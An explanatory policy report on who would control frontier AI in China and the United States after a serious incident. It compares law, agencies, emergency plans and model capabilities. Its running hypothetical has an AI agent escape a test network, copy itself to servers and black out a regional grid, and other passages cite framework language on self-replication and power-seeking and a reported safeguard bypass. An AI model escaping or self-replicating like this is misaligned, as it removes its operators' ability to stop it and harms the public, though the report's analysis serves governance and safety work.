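# Who would control frontier AI after a serious incident: China and the United States compared

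## What control of frontier AI means, and who holds it now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of training them. Private companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these systems. Both governments already have some say over what the companies release, and a serious accident or attack could lead either government to take much more control. Neither has yet faced an AI catastrophe, so predictions of their response have to rely on law, institutions and precedent.

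In a hypothetical incident, a company is testing how well its new AI agent, a model that uses software tools and works through long tasks by itself, can break into computer networks. The test network should have no outside link, but an engineer has left one open. The agent gets out through it, reaches the control computers of a regional power company and disables the grid. Three million people lose electricity on a winter evening. For six hours, the AI company's engineers cannot find all the servers running copies of the agent.

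After a serious incident involving an AI agent, somebody has to decide whether to shut down only the agent or also the underlying model, which millions of ordinary customers use. Somebody also has to decide whether rival companies with similar models must stop too, who reads the logs, and who tells the public what happened. If the company is based in Beijing, those decisions could fall to the internet regulator, the security service or the few people at the top of the Communist Party. If it is based in San Francisco, they could fall to the president, the Commerce Department, a judge or the company's chief executive.

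### Incident, control, consolidation

The blackout is a serious AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's use or behaviour does harm, or nearly does, on a scale that draws in national leaders. Near misses count because leaders may react just as strongly to a blackout that engineers averted by luck. The blackout is also a loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. Many serious incidents would involve no loss of control. If terrorists used a model to help make a pathogen, the model would be doing what its users asked, and governments would probably look first at who has access to such models. After a loss of control, they would have more reason to look at testing and training.

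Control of frontier AI is the power to decide who may train, run, access or switch off frontier systems. Different people can hold the legal authority and the practical ability to carry out these decisions. During the blackout, a data-centre technician could cut power to a rack of chips in minutes but would have no authority to choose which rack, while a minister might have that authority but not know which data centre to call.

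Consolidation is a shift of that power into fewer hands, whether by ownership, licence, order or informal pressure. If five companies each choose their own release dates, and after an incident all five need the same official's approval, control has consolidated even though ownership of the companies has not changed. Tougher regulation does not always consolidate control. A law that gave a dozen agencies and fifty states a veto each would take power from the companies but spread it among more hands. Consolidation is asymmetric when it goes much further or faster in one of two rival countries than in the other.

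### From being informed to owning

A government can hold a little of this power or nearly all of it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay written after an American executive order on frontier AI in June 2026, places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum. This power can be divided into six degrees, and a government can reach the first five without owning anything.

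The weakest form of control is requiring companies to keep the government informed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence, to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. The companies stayed private and could still release whatever models they chose. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

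Testing lets officials examine a model themselves. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, tested the V4 Pro model made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company over which it has no authority (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it, so CAISI's staff could load them onto cloud-based chips and run nine benchmarks. For American companies' unreleased models, the June 2026 order created a voluntary process for giving the government 30 days of access before release.

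In the same month, Washington took the much bigger step of approving a release. The government had restricted access to two models from the American company Anthropic, the publicly available Fable 5 and its cybersecurity counterpart, Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted its export limits on 30 June after a review of national security concerns. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, expected the company to reactivate both models for their users as a result. Anthropic remained privately owned throughout. Licensing is de facto when release depends on government approval though no law requires a licence. One episode does not establish a de facto licensing system, but the Cairo Review also relays reports that AI executives now believe officials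 expect early access and continuous consultation around major launches.

Directing work means telling a company what to build or whom to serve. Defence contractors have long worked this way. Lockheed Martin, for example, is owned by its shareholders but builds the F-35 fighter to the Pentagon's specification. The Cairo Review expects American AI companies to gradually move towards that arrangement, but they have not reached it. In early 2026 a supplier could still refuse some uses, as Anthropic did when it clashed with the Pentagon over mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

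Commandeering compute would give the state priority use of the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. The nearest American precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors give priority to federal orders for ventilators, though the company kept its factories.

Ownership is the last degree of control, but it can bring little power over a company. In 2025 the federal government took a stake of about ten per cent in the chipmaker Intel, with no seat on the board and a promise to vote with the directors on most matters. A Commerce official who could hold back Fable 5 had more power over Anthropic's main product than the government's shares gave it over Intel's. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how Washington might run a single national programme to build human-level AI, argues that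 the government could also control such a project directly without literally nationalizing the companies.

Governments can gain these degrees of control out of order. In the Fable 5 case, officials could restrict a model before they had a reliable way to learn about its flaws. Public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, alerted them to a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic has maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

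### Weights, compute, staff and information

A government would also need control of several things that different people control today. After the blackout, officials would want to secure the weights so that nobody could restart the agent, and to find the compute on which copies were running. They would want access to the few dozen engineers who understand the model, and they would need the logs before they could do any of this sensibly.

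| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, on their own or cloud companies' servers | The developer holds them until release; the leading companies then publish many of them |
| Compute | Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of it, and developers rent or build the rest | Alibaba, other cloud companies and state-owned enterprises; some developers also rent capacity abroad |
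| Staff | Employees of private companies, who can resign | Employees of private companies, in a system with far more means of pressing them to cooperate |
| Information | The developer, then its cloud host, then whichever agencies the company tells | The developer, then regulators, through compulsory filing and registration of models |

The two countries differ most in how their companies release model weights. Open weights are a trained model's parameters, published for anyone to download, copy and run, and no government can recall them. Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing its next model, but it could do nothing about copies of the last one on servers abroad. American companies, including Amazon, also publish weights, but they keep their strongest models closed, and a company can withdraw a closed model from all its customers at once.

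A developer that publishes a model's weights still has one form of control, which is to shape the model before release. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), the Beijing company Moonshot deliberately limited its latest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It is unclear how well such control works. When British and American government testers examined the model's predecessor in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

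The Cairo Review draws attention to the companies that own the computers. If a few cloud firms host the training and use of nearly all American frontier models, a government that wants a model off the market can go to the host as easily as to the developer. In the blackout case, the host may also be the only party able to see every copy of the agent.

### Who holds control in China

Scholars call China's government and the Communist Party bodies that direct it the party-state. The companies that build China's frontier AI are formally separate from it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) groups Moonshot with DeepSeek and the electronics maker Xiaomi. Alibaba and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, belong in the same group. These companies answer to their founders and investors, but also to party-state officials.

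The Politburo is at the top, with some two dozen Party leaders under the general secretary, Xi Jinping. Its smaller standing committee settles the largest questions. The Politburo formally answers to the Party's Central Committee, but in practice the Central Committee follows its lead. After a disaster on the scale of the blackout, the Politburo would set the Party's policy.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles ordinary regulation of online services and generative AI. It is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs, which gives it more weight than a normal ministry. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and names two technical bodies under it, a standards committee known as TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre.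 In September 2025 these two bodies released a framework on AI risks that recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework is not binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into enforceable standards faster than the United States would.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises telecoms networks and promotes the chip and software industries. It answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, and has an interest in keeping the companies productive. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, is also a State Council ministry by law, but it takes direction from Party security bodies, including a national security commission that Xi chairs. It would want to know whether a foreign power had caused the blackout. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the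 Party's armed force. It is commanded by the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, and not by the defence ministry. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, but outsiders would struggle to check this.

So the lines of authority meet in one man, while the agencies below him have different jobs and different reasons to step in. The Cairo Review uses the term "state steering" for the everyday practice, in which officials rely on procurement, filing rules, access to compute and informal instructions, and seldom need to take over a company. They also have a reason not to, since a seized company might lose its best researchers. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. An escape that blacked out a region would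 test that confidence.

### Who holds control in the United States

In the United States, control of frontier AI starts with the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train the leading models and answer to their boards and owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply much of the computing. Each developer can withdraw its own model within hours without anyone's permission.

The president heads the executive branch and can direct its agencies within the powers Congress has granted. The June 2026 order uses that authority and expressly avoids a licensing regime. Under the president, the Commerce Department runs export controls and houses CAISI. The National Security Agency, which breaks and protects codes and networks, is part of the Pentagon and also works under the director of national intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security helps utilities defend themselves,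 and the FBI investigates computer crime. All of these agencies could claim a role in responding to the blackout. The Cairo Review judges that officials, cloud providers and the company improvised their decisions in the Fable 5 affair.

Congress is subject only to the Constitution and the voters. It writes the statutes, funds the agencies and can summon executives to testify, but it usually moves slowly. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. If a company challenges a government order, federal courts, up to the Supreme Court, can suspend it while they decide whether it is lawful. Chinese courts work under Party leadership and offer no comparable check. US states can also pass their own laws and sue companies under them, except where federal law overrides those laws.

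Several people could therefore say no to the president. How much that would slow a determined White House in an emergency depends on the president's legal powers, which are broad.

### How close the two countries' models are

The technical gap between the two countries affects every choice after an incident, because leaders who halt their own companies will ask how soon the other country's companies would catch up. In late 2026 the gap is roughly three months by public scores and probably longer by stricter ones.

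*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026), a comparison by a machine-learning researcher, measures an open model's lag by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched its benchmark score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 some 93 days before. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Kimi did not change in between, so the lag grew by a day each day, and it will keep growing until the next strong Chinese release. Any single figure of this kind therefore depends on the date of measurement. On another index from the same benchmarking firm, Kimi scored 55 at its October launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

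Public benchmarks probably make Chinese models look better than they are. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own paper put the gap at only three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on, and V4 did worse on these than on the tests DeepSeek had picked. CAISI is a US government body, so its results call for some caution, though it published its method and scores. Nobody has published a comparable test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the December gap on unseen tasks could be anywhere from three to eight months.

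The invented blackout depends on skill at cyberattack, where American models clearly led in mid-2026. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model of June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. On 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

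The American lead may be larger than this, because Raschka's dates cover only publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a power company's network should be harder to break into, but an escape like the hypothetical one could still begin in a Chinese laboratory as well as an American one.

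## China's written plans for an AI emergency

If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, officials would start from laws and plans that mainly cover floods, explosions and epidemics. China's legislature has passed no general law on AI. Since 2024, regulators have added several AI documents to the older emergency system, nearly all of them advisory. Officials have ample power to shut down machines and take over property, but it is much less clear who would use that power against an AI system, or when.

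### The Emergency Response Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the Emergency Response Law in 2007 and revised it in June 2024. The revision grew out of a special legislative plan from April 2020 to fix weaknesses that COVID-19 had exposed, according to NPC Observer's *Post-Covid Revisions to China's Emergency Response and Border Health Laws* (2024).

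The NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes, or may cause, serious social harm and needs emergency measures. A near miss can therefore count. The law lists four types of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents, which include crime, terrorism and unrest.

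The law divides the work into four phases. In prevention and preparedness, local governments register hazards and write response plans, and every organisation has to look for dangers on its own premises. Monitoring and early warning covers collecting reports and issuing alerts, which run from blue up to red. Response and rescue begins when the emergency happens and includes most of the coercive powers. In recovery and reconstruction, governments lift the restrictions, repair the damage and investigate the cause.

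China grades accidents, natural disasters and health events as especially serious, serious, relatively serious or common. The State Council, or a ministry it chooses, sets the thresholds. The county government where the event happens must act first and report upwards, skipping a level if necessary. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 normally puts the county in command of a common event, the city in command of a relatively serious one, and the provincial Party committee and government in command of the top two grades.

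In principle, even a catastrophe starts under provincial command. If it exceeds what the province can handle, the next level of government steps in. For especially serious events, the State Council makes the decisions under the premier's leadership. It can set up a national command whose orders have the same legal force as the State Council's. The PLA joins the response on orders from the State Council and the Central Military Commission.

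Any government from county level upwards can requisition equipment, buildings, vehicles and other property. It must return them promptly afterwards and pay fair compensation for their use or any loss. The government in charge can also close sites, ban the use of equipment and halt business activity that might spread the harm. Officials must keep these measures proportionate to the danger and choose the least intrusive option where several would work.

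Because these measures must stop once the government lifts the emergency response, the law by itself does not support lasting consolidation. It would let officials run a developer's data centre for a week, but they would need other powers, such as the registration rules for generative AI, to keep control of the developer's next model. The law's penalties do not support lasting consolidation either. A company whose failure to take precautions leads to an emergency faces a fine of at most one million yuan (roughly $140,000), which is trivial for Alibaba, although officials can also suspend its business or revoke its permits.

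### One mention of AI in the national plan

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the national plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full. The plan mentions AI once, listing "artificial intelligence security" among many things that authorities should monitor, such as earthquakes, infectious diseases, crop pests, unusual financial activity and data security. Officials are to look for early signs of trouble, share what they find and propose warnings. The plan does not define an AI incident, set thresholds for one or name a lead agency.

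Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this entry as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The entry is weak evidence for this, because the same list includes crop pests. The paper also cites better evidence, Xi Jinping's speech to a Politburo study session in April 2025, in which he called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

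The plan is more useful on cyberattacks. Cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents count as accidents, and the CAC coordinates the response. Under the plan, officials should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary. That instruction would suit an AI emergency well, though its drafters may not have had AI in mind.

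Special plans for each field are supposed to fill in the details. For example, the industry ministry's (MIIT's) plan for data security incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, defines such an incident, sets criteria for four grades of severity, and names a leading group inside the ministry to take charge.

Judging by the official account, China's emergency plan for 2026 to 2030 does not give AI more attention than before. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) describes a State Council programme for workplace safety and disaster relief, with 17 key projects and a shift towards prevention, but does not mention AI incidents.

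### The emergency guide for generative AI

The closest thing to a special plan for AI is a guide from TC260, the standards committee under the CAC. TC260 adopted it on 15 September 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, 2025) and published it a week later. The guide is for companies that offer generative AI services and the government departments that handle security incidents.

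TC260 took the guide's ten categories of incident from an existing national standard on information security incidents, GB/T 20986-2023, rather than writing new ones for AI. They include harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Zhang and colleagues add that the guide covers cyberattacks generated with AI, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. Each incident gets one of four severity levels, based on the importance of the affected service and data, the provider's loss of business and the harm to society.

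The guide has its own version of the four phases:

- **Preparation.** The provider writes response plans for each category and level, appoints an incident team, and runs training and drills. It also keeps a store of known risks and libraries of keywords, and strengthens its defences against network attack.
- **Monitoring and early warning.** The provider sets a monitoring strategy, analyses the data and installs automatic alerts. The guide recommends checking the model's inputs and outputs in real time.
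- **Response.** Staff assess the incident, activate the plan, investigate, fix the problem, restore the service and test it. They report incidents of Level 3 and above immediately and the rest routinely.
- **Review.** The provider evaluates what happened, runs simulations and updates its procedures.

A competent cloud company would do most of this anyway. The guide is not binding, so a provider would not break the law merely by ignoring it. TC260 wrote it to help companies comply with a binding regulation, the CAC's Interim Measures of August 2023 on generative AI services.

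Advisory standards can become binding in practice in China. GB/T 45654-2025, the basic security standard for generative AI, is formally a recommendation, but Zhang and colleagues treat its documents and tests as requirements a provider must meet before offering a model to the public. However, CSET, a Washington research centre, wrote in a note to its translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* that it was unclear how far officials could enforce the stricter measures, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

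The guide's coverage is a bigger problem than its status. The consultancy Trivium China headlined its 2025 report on the guide *TC260 releases genAI content control standard*. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, noted in *AI Safety in China #23* that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks.

### Loss of control in the frameworks, the law and the agent rules

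The language about AI escaping human control comes from other documents, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks. The first, from September 2024, says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI will obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and that it might then compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, adds a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to the start of this sequence. It also adds a governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", as Reuters reported in September 2026. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

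The wording is strong for a document written under a regulator's guidance, but the frameworks are technical guidance and create no powers. The circuit breakers that version 2.0 recommends would help little until someone had the authority and means to use them. Whether either state could switch off its AI is a separate question. TC260 has since produced a third version, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) covered in September 2026.

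Binding law has changed less. In October 2025 the legislature amended the 2016 Cybersecurity Law to add a clause on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. The clause also endorses the use of AI for cyber defence. Concordia AI sees the clause mainly as a policy signal, since it creates no new obligations for developers and does not directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks.

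The rules on AI agents fit the escape scenario best. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines under which developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Reuters describes the provisions as requirements, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not meet them.

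Regulators got some practice in early 2026, when Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source agent. CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and a state-backed industry alliance told organisations to shut down abnormal behaviour as soon as they found it. These measures applied to the agent's users. After an escape, officials would have to deal with the developer, its cloud provider and the victims at the same time.

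### An agent escapes from a Beijing company

Suppose the company in the hypothetical blackout is based in Beijing. Its agent copies itself to a rented data centre in Inner Mongolia and disables the grid in Hebei, the province around Beijing.

Officials would first have to classify the event. The national plan counts cybersecurity incidents and failures of public facilities as accidents, so "accident" is the natural label. But an attack on a power grid also looks like sabotage. If a person had directed the agent, the attack would be a public security incident, which is graded separately and coordinated by the Ministry of Public Security. No published text settles how to classify an attack that has no human attacker. The national plan allows for overlap between types and asks officials to analyse each case, which leaves the choice to whoever is in charge at the time.

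The generative AI guide might not apply, because its duties fall on companies that provide a service and this agent was still in internal testing. The May 2026 agent guidelines would fit better, but they mostly concern capabilities the developer should have had before the incident.

The next step is to grade the incident. A regional blackout in winter would probably receive one of the top two grades, whatever its cause. An AI agent that had copied itself to a thousand servers but done no damage yet could receive a low one, because the guide's criteria cover services, data, business losses and social harm, but not whether anyone can still stop the system. The instruction to escalate decisively in extreme cases might make up for a low grade, provided that somebody recognised the case as extreme.

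Hebei's Party committee and government would take command of the response to the blackout. But the developer is in Beijing and the servers are in Inner Mongolia, and neither of those governments takes orders from Hebei. Under the plan, when an emergency crosses regional boundaries, the regions respond jointly or their common superior takes over. The common superior of these three provincial-level governments is the central leadership, so the State Council would probably be in charge within hours, perhaps through a national command with members from the Central Military Commission's departments.

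The CAC would coordinate the cyber side, but would have less authority than if it were in command. The plan has no rule for settling the dispute if the CAC wants the servers kept running to preserve evidence and Hebei wants them off, and rivalry among the agencies could make it worse. The plan also differs from the law on who leads the response to the gravest events. The law puts the premier in charge, but the plan gives the decisions to the Central Committee and the State Council together.

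The commander could issue many different orders, most of which are listed in the later chapters of the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024).

| Order | Article of the law | Use after the escape | Limit or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or restrict the use of equipment | 73 | Switch off the servers in Inner Mongolia | No guidance on which machines to choose if nobody can identify the copies |
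| Halt business activity that may spread the harm | 73 | Suspend the developer's testing and public services | Unclear whether it reaches rival companies with similar models |
| Requisition property | 12, 76 | Take over the data centre | Unclear whether model weights count as property, or how officials would return a file they had copied |
| Require people with special skills to help | 73 | Put the developer's engineers to work on containment | No clear reach over staff abroad |
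| Demand information | 83 | Obtain logs and server lists | Other laws may create exceptions, and weights are again a doubtful case |
| Control the electricity supply in an area | 74 | Cut power to the data centre's district | Available only for public security incidents |
| Take control measures for the whole economy | 75 | Restrict cloud computing nationally | Requires grave disruption to the national economy |

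The most explicit power to cut a data centre's electricity applies only if officials classify the event as a public security incident. This restriction may not matter much, because a ban on using the servers would have nearly the same effect. If all these measures failed, the State Council or the legislature's Standing Committee could declare a state of emergency, and the Standing Committee could authorise further measures.

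These plans do not help with copies of an AI model on servers abroad. If an emergency outside China harms Chinese citizens, the foreign ministry leads the response, but it cannot order a data centre in Singapore, for example, to shut down.

Under the plan, whoever starts the emergency response also ends it, once the threat is under control or gone. But no text explains how officials should establish that no copy of an AI agent is still running. Until they establish this, they have a reason to keep control of the servers, so their temporary power might last.

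### The argument for duties before an emergency

Zhang and colleagues think the main weakness is in prevention, before any emergency response begins. They compare emergency preparedness to fire safety and focus more on fire-resistant building codes than on fire escapes. They mainly have in mind emergencies in which someone uses a model to help build weapons of mass destruction, or a model evades its makers, gathers resources and copies itself. A commander with every power in the table might act too late to stop either, so the most important duties would have to apply while a company is still developing and testing the model. China's rules already provide for assessments before launch and for incident reporting, but Zhang and colleagues find that measures to reduce catastrophic risk throughout research and development are underdeveloped.

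Zhang and colleagues' remedy is the frontier safety policy, in which a developer names dangerous capability levels in advance, commits to testing for them, and sets out the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches each one. A company might decide, for example, that once a model can break into a defended network without help, all further tests must run on machines with no physical link to the internet. If the Beijing company had adopted and followed such a rule, its test network would not have had the open link. Zhang and colleagues fit these policies into the first two phases of the Emergency Response Law, where the thresholds serve as preparation and the regular tests as early warning.

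China's Interim Measures already require providers of public generative AI that could influence opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues would use this approval process to enforce two more requirements, a frontier safety policy and a pass in tests for dangerous capabilities. The policy would have to include thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that a plan exists before it is needed.

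Voluntary promises have not worked. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, were among the twenty that promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. By the end of 2025 none had done so, and neither had many of the other signatories. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's current measures primarily target content and security harms. The 31 risks in the basic security standard concern harmful content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Officials who have spent three years checking what chatbots write about politics may have little skill at testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and perhaps little interest in doing so. A registry also covers a model only when the company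 wants to offer it to the public, and the agent that blacked out Hebei had not reached that stage.

Some evidence weighs against this reply. A February 2024 draft of the basic security requirements told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, and it mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two of them high risk, and one of its concerns was how often non-professionals could obtain complete attack code. Regulators can already make companies pass tests for 31 risks, so they could add a few more risks to those tests. The reply is right about the current rules, but it is a weak reason to think they won't change.

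Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier safety policies have limits. The policies work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen and can test for, and they rely on companies to report honestly on themselves. Companies can also change their policies. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to write the duty into law. Even then, a safety policy would only make an escape less likely, and officials would still need to decide whose orders the data centre in Inner Mongolia has to follow.

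## The Party, state security and the army: who would take charge in China

In the Hebei blackout, the emergency law would put the premier in command of the data centre in Inner Mongolia. But the premier carries out the Party leaders' decisions, and several bodies would compete to advise those leaders and act for them. The main ones are the Party commissions under Xi, which would work through the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army.

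### The commissions and the CAC

A Party commission is a group of senior leaders that settles questions too broad for one ministry. Xi chairs the cyberspace and national security commissions, the two that could take charge of an AI emergency. Their authority comes mostly from the Party's control over careers, since an official who ignored a commission would soon lose his job. The 2015 National Security Law also gives the central leadership body for national security the legal power to make decisions in that field. The State Council called for the Party's "absolute leadership" of security work in its 2025 white paper on national security.

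The CAC's legal powers are broad but ordinary. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, it can order a provider to suspend its service. It also hosts the cybersecurity review office, through which thirteen agencies, including the MSS, examine whether a company's data handling or purchases threaten national security. Because many public models must be registered, CAC officials already know most of the leading developers.

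After an escape, CAC officials would want to keep the case, partly to stop another agency from blaming their rules. They could also claim to have anticipated the risk. On 14 September 2026 the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework, which focuses on autonomous agents and robots and treats loss of control as a core risk (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

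The CAC would be weaker as a commander. Its expertise is in content rules, and because it ranks as a ministry, it cannot give orders to a provincial Party secretary or a general. A dispute with Hebei over switching off the servers would go up to the cyberspace commission and, if serious enough, to Xi. That arrangement can produce a decision within minutes, or delay one if officials are afraid to wake him.

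### The Ministry of State Security

Local offices of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) answer to the ministry in Beijing, which gives it an advantage over most civilian agencies. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens 2025) describes reforms in 2016 and 2017 that appear to have moved authority over local state security officials from local Party committees to the ministry's own hierarchy. In an incident that spanned Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia, MSS officers would share a commander from the start, while the three provincial governments would have to wait for one.

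The ministry also has strong legal powers if the case involves spying. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage and the powers of investigators, according to the South China Morning Post's *China needs to 'proactively defend' against spies, state security minister says*. The definition now includes cyberattacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure by spy organisations or people working with them. Investigators may inspect a company's equipment, demand its data and stop suspects from leaving the country. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies and citizens to assist intelligence work, so a developer could not realistically refuse to hand over its logs.

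But an AI agent's escape through an engineer's mistake would not be espionage. The MSS could open an investigation on suspicion of foreign sabotage, and a power cut near the capital would make that suspicion easy to justify. Once its officers found no foreign involvement, they would lose their best legal ground for staying in charge. How long that took would matter a great deal, because other agencies would be setting up their own arrangements in the meantime.

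The ministry's role in AI now consists largely of issuing warnings and, reportedly, acquiring chips. In an early post about ChatGPT and similar systems, it wrote that AI might "fundamentally change" the national security landscape, as Cai reported. It has since warned about "AI relay stations", services that resell access to many models at once. MLex took this warning as a sign that Beijing was looking beyond developers to the infrastructure around them. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) carried a report that the minister, Chen Yixin, leads an MSS working group that helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. If the report is right, the ministry has worked to keep developers supplied and would be reluctant to see them shut for long.

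The MSS has hackers who could also reach copies of the agent on servers abroad, where the emergency law does not apply. Greitens reports that analysts think groups linked to the MSS have probably overtaken those linked to the PLA in sophistication and breadth. Sending hackers after the copies would risk a second international incident.

The ministry has no experience of running an industry, and Xi has not always trusted it. He came to power shortly after the authorities reportedly broke up a network of American informants, including some inside the MSS. Zhou Yongkang, the security chief whom Xi later purged, was also rumoured to have great influence over the ministry. Xi responded by purging and reorganising it. Chen, the current minister, ran the later discipline campaign across the security system before taking over the MSS.

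Chen may matter more than his ministry. He was a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province from 2002 to 2007 and served as Party secretary of Wuhan. In early 2020 the leadership sent him back to help oversee the city's response to COVID-19. Xi could use him the same way after an AI incident, as a trusted member of a central task force, without giving the MSS control of the whole response.

### What Chen Yixin asked for

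Chen set out his view of AI on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, called the article one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses AI's dangers. The Chinese text lists six risks:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours. Chen wrote that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026.
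2. AI makes it quicker and cheaper to find software flaws and write malware. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China.
3. Foreign intelligence agencies collect secrets with AI, and Chinese users leak them by putting sensitive material into foreign products. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw add to the problem because outsiders can take over a user's device remotely.
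4. Countries that lead in AI restrict exports and keep their models closed, in the name of national security.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions unsettle public administration, and the law lags behind.
6. AI is transforming warfare, for which Chen cited the American and Israeli war with Iran.

None of the six is an AI system escaping its operators, though the fifth comes closest, with a remark about who bears responsibility when a system decides by itself. Most of the others involve a hostile person or state using AI against China. The CAC's new framework, which came out a day later, treats loss of control as a core risk. In a blackout, the MSS may therefore first suspect an attacker, and the CAC a fault. Business Standard similarly saw Chen's priorities as political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

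Chen's requests were moderate. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, faster work on AI laws and an "AI security supervision platform" to monitor risks and give early warning. He also asked for more research on chips and basic software.

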